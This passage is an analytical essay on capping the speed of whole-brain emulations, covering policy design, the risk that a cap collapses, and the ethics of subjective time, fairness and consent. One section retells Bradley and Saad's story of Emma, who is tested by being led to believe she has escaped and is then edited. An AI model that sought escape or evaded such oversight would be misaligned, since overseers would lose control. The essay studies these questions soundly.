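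His case against a fixed six-month pause also applies to a speed cap. During a pause on large training runs, chips and algorithms keep improving, and when the pause ends companies can use all the improvements at once. He calls this stored-up progress an overhang. Progress after the pause is then faster than it would have been, so a pause that ends too early leaves no extra time for the dangerous period and may leave less. He would instead start slowing progress before AI reaches the range of abilities where preparation does the most good, and continue until AI has passed through it.

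He would set a hard limit on a company's research computing, with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. He thinks hard limits suit dangers that appear suddenly and taxes suit harms that grow gradually. A speed cap could do the same by forbidding speeds above 5×, say, and taxing subjective time above 1×. The tax would deter companies that wanted slightly faster office work, but a government trying to finish a weapon before its rival would pay it, so the tax could not replace the limit.

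He would also raise a company's limit if it produced an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can handle the extra danger. Similarly, an emulation operator could earn a higher speed by showing that its records were reliable, its staff reviewed the work and it could stop an emulation within minutes. This would reward safety without giving anyone a permanent exemption, but the regulator would need enough expertise to reject a bad case.

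He suggests deciding when to slow down by using automatic triggers, or a schedule that applies unless officials override it. Automatic triggers work better for speed than for general ability, because officials can define speed exactly, at least for detailed emulations. He notes a disagreement over whether to pass a weak limit early. Doing so makes it easier to tighten the limit later, but it also gives a government a tool that it may use badly. Better software could suddenly make emulations faster without new hardware, which favours passing the limit early.

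### If the cap might not last

A cap could collapse before its legal end, through repeal, war, or a rival state's refusal to comply. Suppose the risk of collapse is constant at one in twelve per month. The chance that the cap survives *t* months is then about e^(−*t*/12), which is 13.5 per cent for two years. If the cap can collapse only at the end of each month, the two-year chance is (11/12)^24, or 12.4 per cent. The one-in-twelve figure is invented, so the table also shows two lower risks.

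| Monthly risk of collapse | Survives 6 months | Survives 1 year | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 60 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 1 in 120 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

If the risk of the cap ending is one in twelve each month, the cap lasts a year on average and has an even chance of lasting about eight months. The monthly risk would have to be below about one in 35 for the cap to have an even chance of lasting two years, and below about one in 230 for it to have a 90 per cent chance.

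If collapse is likely, the order of the work matters. Suppose the same officials must set up signed records of brain time, which takes six months, and create a court for disputes about emulations, which takes two years, one after the other. If they start with the records, they have a 61 per cent chance of finishing them and an 8 per cent chance of also finishing the court. If they start with the court, they have a 13.5 per cent chance of finishing it and an 8 per cent chance of also finishing the records. The court would have to be about ten times as valuable as the records to justify starting with it.

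Officials should also prefer work that would remain useful if the cap collapsed. Trained inspectors, emulation programs that have already been examined, and emergency powers already in law would still help if speeds jumped. A five-year study that reports only at the end would probably produce nothing, but it might be worth doing if it published usable results every few months.

The risk that a cap will collapse strengthens the case for licensed research in one respect, because fast emulations could finish important work first. At 1,000×, they could do a hundred years of sequential safety work in about five weeks, and a cap with a one-in-twelve monthly risk of collapse has a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. But if people spent ten hours reviewing every hundred hours of work, the research would take about ten years, and the cap would almost certainly have collapsed by then. Licensed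 research therefore has this advantage only if people already trust the emulations enough to do without that much review.

A constant risk is only the simplest assumption. The risk might fall as officials gained experience and operators got used to the rules. It might also rise, because hardware would get faster each year and increase the reward for breaking the cap. In that case the cap would be most useful early, and a plan that left the difficult work to the last years would fail.

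### The cost of waiting

A cap delays whatever fast emulations would have produced, including medicines and safety research. The loss is small at first, when emulations are slow and so expensive that few people would use them, and it grows as they become faster and cheaper.

Delay can also add to the danger it is meant to reduce. Shulman points out that a business or state that waits for trustworthy emulations risks losing an enormous competitive advantage, and that a longer wait makes it more likely that somebody will deploy untrustworthy ones widely. A strict cap lengthens the wait if fast emulations would have helped to build trustworthy ones. A slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal the technology, as felipecalerof notes of AI, so a slowdown can do net harm if nobody uses the time to prepare.

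The overhang grows for as long as the cap lasts. Suppose emulations could run at 5× when the cap began, and a 1× cap lasted ten years. If the links between chips still set the limit and kept improving at their recent rate, the same operators could run emulations at about 27× when the cap ended. If processing speed set the limit instead, they could reach about 1,200×. Felipecalerof thinks that a long slowdown in AI might shrink the overhang it creates by reducing demand for new chips. A cap on emulations alone would not, because AI companies would still be buying chips.

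He also expects a growing overhang to make enforcement harder, since more people can afford to break the limit and each gains more from it. A 1× cap held for decades would therefore need steadily better inspection to stay as effective. Raising it in steps would relieve some of this pressure, but institutions would have to adapt to each new speed before the next step.

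## Whether a cap would be fair to emulations

A speed cap wrongs nobody if emulations are only programs, but if they are persons, it limits how much of their lives they can live by a given date. During a ten-year transition, an emulation that could run at 5× would live 50 years without a cap and 10 years under a cap of 1×. Enforcing the cap through chips would also let officials decide whether an emulated person could run at all.

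Nobody can yet prove whether an emulation would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be, and that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever material they run on. Sandberg was more cautious, suggesting in a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* that it might be best to assume an emulation has the same mental processes as the brain it copies. On either view, a legislature would have to consider emulations' interests before anyone had settled the question.

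### A right to run in real time

In the same talk, Sandberg asked whether human emulations have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time so that they can interact with the society around them. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) argues that human rights typically depend on interactions with other people and with institutions, which a large difference in speed makes troublesome or impossible. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a person's five-second reply as lasting 83 minutes. One running at a thousandth of human speed would take almost three hours to say what a person says in ten seconds. Sandberg concludes that emulated people need access to real-time interaction if they are to enjoy human rights.

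This argument supports a minimum speed. An operator would have to run an emulation at 1× when it wanted to talk to people, but the argument gives no reason to prevent faster speeds at other times. An emulation that thought at 1,000× all night and slowed to 1× for breakfast with its family would have everything Sandberg asks for.

A cap of 1× is barely compatible with the right to a minimum speed of 1×, because the two together leave only one legal speed. The details of the cap could violate the right. Under a daily average, an emulation that had used up its allowance by working fast would have to stay switched off for the rest of the day, even if its daughter called. Enforcing the cap with chips that fall to 1 per cent of their performance when a licence lapses would be worse, because an emulation would then run far too slowly to hold a conversation.

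The right to be run would be expensive at first. At the forum post's price of $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously in real time would cost about $350 million a year. Guaranteeing it one hour a day would cost about $15 million a year, if the operator could store it cheaply the rest of the time.

### Hanson's objection to piecemeal rights

George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article, had already proposed a list of rights for emulations, including rights not to be shut down against their will, to keep their mental states private and to copy themselves or refuse to. He wanted to add Sandberg's time-rate rights. Hanson objected in his blog post *Random Rights Are Bad*. He compares the list to a law that would entitle every diner to free drinks, a waiter and a seat by the window. Under such a law, food trucks would close, and people who wanted a cheap meal would have to pay for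 an expensive one or go without.

Hanson thinks emulations would usually choose each new life by negotiating with employers and landlords over the terms on which a new copy would live. A law that requires every life to include real time can rule out the cheaper lives. Since cost is roughly proportional to speed, the law would make a life at a thousandth of human speed about a thousand times more expensive, so fewer such emulations would exist. He also thinks Sandberg's reasoning is too broad, since it would seem to forbid people today from living somewhere remote or refusing to buy a smartphone.

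Hanson accepts laws against forcing emulations into lives they did not choose. He also agrees that limiting people's options sometimes helps them, but he thinks such cases are rare and wants a specific argument for each. This fits his earlier preference for accepting uploads rather than banning them.

One commenter on the post answers that emulations could waive their rights, so anyone who wanted a cheap life could still have one. But employers could then hire only those who waived. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar problem with relying on consent. If there is demand for compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their terms.

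Hanson's argument about cost doesn't apply to a cap, because a slower life is usually cheaper. His general argument does apply, since a cap rules out every life faster than the limit. But supporters of a cap have the kind of specific argument he asks for, because a limit on everyone can leave all the competitors in a race for speed better off.

Another commenter thinks Hanson is answering the complaint that rich emulations could run too fast for poor ones to follow, leaving the poor ones with no voice in important decisions. On this reading, a right to take part in society supports a maximum speed, because others can shut out somebody running at 1× by speeding up. The commenter thinks Hanson would reject the complaint, as he would reject a rule against rich people living on a private island. The comparison is weak if the people on the island make the laws for everyone else.

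### Whether a faster minute counts for more

How much an emulation loses under a cap depends partly on how we count its time. An emulation running at 2× that has a toothache for one minute of clock time lives through two minutes of pain. Bostrom and Shulman's view that running a computation in half the time leaves the experience unchanged implies that this is as bad as two minutes of pain at normal speed.

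In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that how long a pain feels does not in itself affect how bad it is. Beliefs about how long a pain lasted don't matter, since someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. He then examines two other theories of what the feeling of duration could be.

According to one theory, time feels slow when a person's thoughts run fast compared with outside events. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible as an account of the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to the world.

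On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. If a pain came in short bursts separated by unconscious gaps, a higher frame rate could make it worse by packing the bursts closer together. But it would be worse because it filled more clock time, so this does not support measuring pain by subjective time. The effect is also limited. If the bursts and gaps were equally long, closing every gap would only double the pain, even for a mind running a million times faster.

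Many people are confident in subjective time because of how they think about simulations, and Mogensen disputes this reasoning with an example. Engineers record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone from birth to death and replay it on a computer, once in under an hour and once over decades. Both runs contain the same experiences and feel the same from the inside, so it is natural to think that the two lives are equally good. Mogensen replies that nobody can call the runs indistinguishable without first deciding which moments to compare. If we match moments by the clock, the runs differ greatly. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed the conclusion. Allowing any one-to-one matching doesn't help either. A steady pain lasting one second would then be indistinguishable from one lasting two, because each moment *t* of the first matches moment 2*t* of the second, yet the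 longer pain is surely worse.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the opposite view. It first argues that subjective time is real, because if engineers slowed down a simulated person and her experience did not slow down too, she would experience a conversation before it took place, which is absurd. It then distinguishes the idea that wellbeing is an amount of value that exists in the world from the idea that wellbeing matters only because it is good for somebody. On the second idea, the question is how much wellbeing happens to a given amount of that person, and subjective time is supposed to measure this. The draft also considers Mogensen's reply that people may be nothing more than their feelings, in which case the person and the wellbeing are not separate things to compare.

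The argument about the conversation shows that experience speeds up and slows down with the program, but Mogensen can accept that and still deny that it matters for welfare. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have refuted the view that subjective time matters. In an online summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he gives 10 to 30 per cent as a plausible credence that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and says his view is not very stable. His position also has an awkward consequence. If welfare depends on clock time, running a happy simulated life a thousand times slower makes it a thousand times better, although the person has no more thoughts or friends than before.

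How much an emulation would lose under a cap depends on which side of the dispute is right. The table shows this for an emulation with a good life that is slowed from 5× to 1×, counting only how its experiences feel.

| What ends the emulation's life | If subjective time counts | If clock time counts |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, after 20 calendar years | loses four-fifths (100 years become 20) | loses nothing (20 years either way) |
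| Old age, after 100 subjective years | loses nothing (100 years either way) | gains fivefold (20 years become 100) |

If the length of a life should be measured in subjective time, a cap does the most harm to emulations whose lives will end on a fixed date, perhaps because a hardware contract expires. For other emulations, it mostly delays their experiences. If the length of a life should be measured in clock time, a cap either does no harm or makes a good life better, but it makes a miserable life worse.

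The method of slowing may also matter. A commenter on Mogensen's summary points out that reducing a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves, and argues that these waits should count for no more than periods of unconsciousness. If that is right, an emulation held to 1× by chips that are idle half the time has experiences during only half of each day. The cap would then reduce its experience on either way of counting.

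Mogensen's argument is about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but a life contains other things. Whichever philosopher is right, an emulated novelist held to 1× for ten years will have a fifth of the writing time she would have had at 5×. A higher speed would not help her see her granddaughter grow up, however, because that depends on calendar time.

### Making minds safe and treating them well

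*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a conflict between safety and ethical treatment that any safety rule for emulations has to face. In its story, a company in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of their brains, and engineers adjust her until she can think. To check whether her goals are safe, they put her in virtual situations that tempt her to act against humanity or let her believe she has escaped. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and alter her brain. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold.

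Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Several of these wrongs are part of the safety work. Engineers can't learn how Emma would behave if she were free without making her believe she is free, and they can't get her informed consent to a deception. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until somebody solves these problems, though they do not claim an ethical method is impossible.

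Emma's case is harsher than that of an emulation copied from one person. A faithful copy would already have that person's values, so it would not need millions of years of adjustment to acquire them. An operator who distrusted the copy might still confine or edit it.

A cap could reduce that temptation, because people can supervise an emulation at 1× while it works. It would also make mistreatment on Emma's scale much harder. One stage of her training takes about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. That would require a single emulation running at more than five million times human speed or, under a 1× cap, more than five million copies running at once.

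A cap would also help protect emulations from smaller abuses. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services, because an owner could secretly imprison or torture one inside a computer. If such a service took two months to act on a report, a victim running at 1,000× would experience more than a lifetime of waiting, compared with two months for a victim running at 1×. If the badness of pain depends on how long it lasts in clock time, both victims' pain is equally bad, and this argument for a cap is much weaker.

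### Whether a cap is easier to justify than confinement or editing

A 1× cap fits Bradley and Saad's description of stunting, since it would artificially limit what an emulation can do, mostly for reasons other than the emulation's own good. But it would not change the emulation's memory, judgement or values, and the limit would be the speed at which every human has lived. Taking away a speed that somebody has used for years seems worse than never allowing it, which is another reason to pass a cap before the first emulation runs.

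Unlike much of what happens to Emma, a cap works even when the person knows all about it. A capped emulation could read the law, campaign against it and challenge it in court, and would keep their opinion of the cap after it ended. Editing can remove the objection along with the danger, as when the company deletes Emma's new belief that humans should not dominate AI systems.

Confining an emulation is easier to reverse than editing it, but confinement takes away an innocent person's freedom of movement as well as their time. A cap implies no accusation against anyone, provided it is general. A law barring any person from running faster than 1× would also cover biological people, who already run at that speed. If the law exempted AI built from scratch, emulations would have to compete for work with machines that could legally run faster, and they would bear nearly all the burden of a rule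 that protects everyone.

The cap would also have to be temporary and reviewable in practice. A cap that lasted until human officials could keep up with emulations running at 1,000× human speed would in effect be permanent, and a permanent limit on one class of people is much harder to defend than a ten-year one. Denying emulations a say in the review would be the last of Bradley and Saad's ten wrongs. Giving each emulation a vote is difficult if somebody can copy voters, but a right to bring a case in court doesn't depend on how many emulations there are.

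Defenders of a cap would still be asking some people to make a sacrifice for the safety of others. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such arguments, because people have often justified atrocities against outsiders as good for their own group. Their warning applies here, since a mostly biological public would decide what emulations must give up. They also reject a company's excuse that it may mistreat Emma because its rivals would do worse. If every company reasons this way, together they create the race they fear. A cap avoids that objection if it binds all competitors.

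Compensation could make a cap fairer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may be owed something for restrictions that protect the public, and that societies could store early AIs and compensate them once the danger has passed. An emulation held to 1× for ten years would experience 40 fewer years than it would at 5×. If emulations could run at about 27× when the cap ended, a speed estimated from recent improvements in the links between chips, a grant of hardware could make up those years in about 18 months. It could not restore the chance to work on a project that mattered only during the transition. Bradley and Saad add that a benefit to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another, so compensation would be owed to the particular emulations that had lived under the cap.

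The power that comes with enforcement is harder to justify. An official who can stop an emulation by refusing to renew a licence has more control over that person than a prison governor has over a prisoner. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, treats this kind of vulnerability as mainly a matter of designing institutions well. A cap could be designed so that an emulation whose licence lapsed kept running at 1× while a court looked into it, and so that nobody could switch a person off without a hearing. A chip can't easily provide the 1× fallback by itself, because it would have to detect which program it was running and how fast.

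### A prison sentence

Suppose a court sentences an emulation to four years in prison. The judge has to say whether these are calendar years or subjective ones.

| Speed in prison | Four calendar years | Four subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 subjective years | 4 calendar years |
| 5× | 20 subjective years | about 9½ months |
| 1,000× | 4,000 subjective years | 35 hours |

If prison is meant to protect the public, calendar time matters, and a fraudster released after 35 hours would barely have been away. If it is meant to reform the prisoner, subjective time probably matters, because people change through what they experience. If it is meant to punish, the answer depends on whether subjective time or clock time determines how much a prisoner suffers. If subjective time does, four calendar years at 1,000× is a monstrous sentence of 4,000 years. If clock time does, those four years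 are no more painful than four years at 1×, and 35 hours at 1,000× is hardly a punishment, even though the prisoner experiences four years.

For an emulation running at a 1× cap, experienced time equals calendar time, so a court can set a prison sentence without deciding which should count. The cap also stops a prison from speeding up inmates to make them suffer longer, but not from pausing them to save money. Pausing an emulation for four years would protect the public, and the emulation would feel nothing, but its family would be four years older when it returned. A fair system would therefore also need a minimum speed in prison.

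A cap differs from a prison sentence in what it takes away, despite the complaint that it is a kind of sentence itself. An emulation held to 1× instead of 5× for ten years loses 40 subjective years, more than most murderers serve. But it lives normally during those ten years and loses only time it might have had, whereas a prisoner spends the years locked up. Biological people also live at 1×, so if missing out on that extra time counted as a sentence, they would be serving it too.

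### Consent before scanning

Suppose a dying woman agrees in writing that her emulation will run at 1× speed until the cap ends, and technicians then scan her brain. Her consent is better than any Emma could give. Bradley and Saad point out that engineers would have to shape Emma's mind before she could agree to the shaping. The dying woman is already an adult with a mind of her own, and nobody needs to deceive her about the cap.

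Her signature binds the emulation only if the emulation is the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think the original can survive as an emulation, but if they are wrong, she has signed for somebody else. She also can't know what life as an emulation is like, or whether she will come to want more speed. Her only alternative is death, so her agreement doesn't show that she thinks the cap is fair. And since the cap mainly benefits other people, the standard for her consent should be high. Bradley and Saad make the same point about kidney donation, where doctors need much stronger evidence of consent from someone donating to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment.

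The emulation might later change its mind. The government could not exempt it, because a cap that people could leave whenever they liked would not restrain the ones it was meant for. The government could offer to store the emulation until the cap ended, so that it could skip the transition instead of living at 1×. That would be a real choice only if the emulation trusted a future government to restart it, and it would still lose the company of everyone who had aged or died in the meantime.

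A cap has to bind people who never agreed to it, as most laws do, so consent can't be its main justification. Consent can still show that nobody brought a person into a capped life against their will, but one signature before the scan is not enough to show this. Officials could ask the emulation again after its first year, and they should ask each copy separately, because one person's agreement doesn't show that all of her copies agree.
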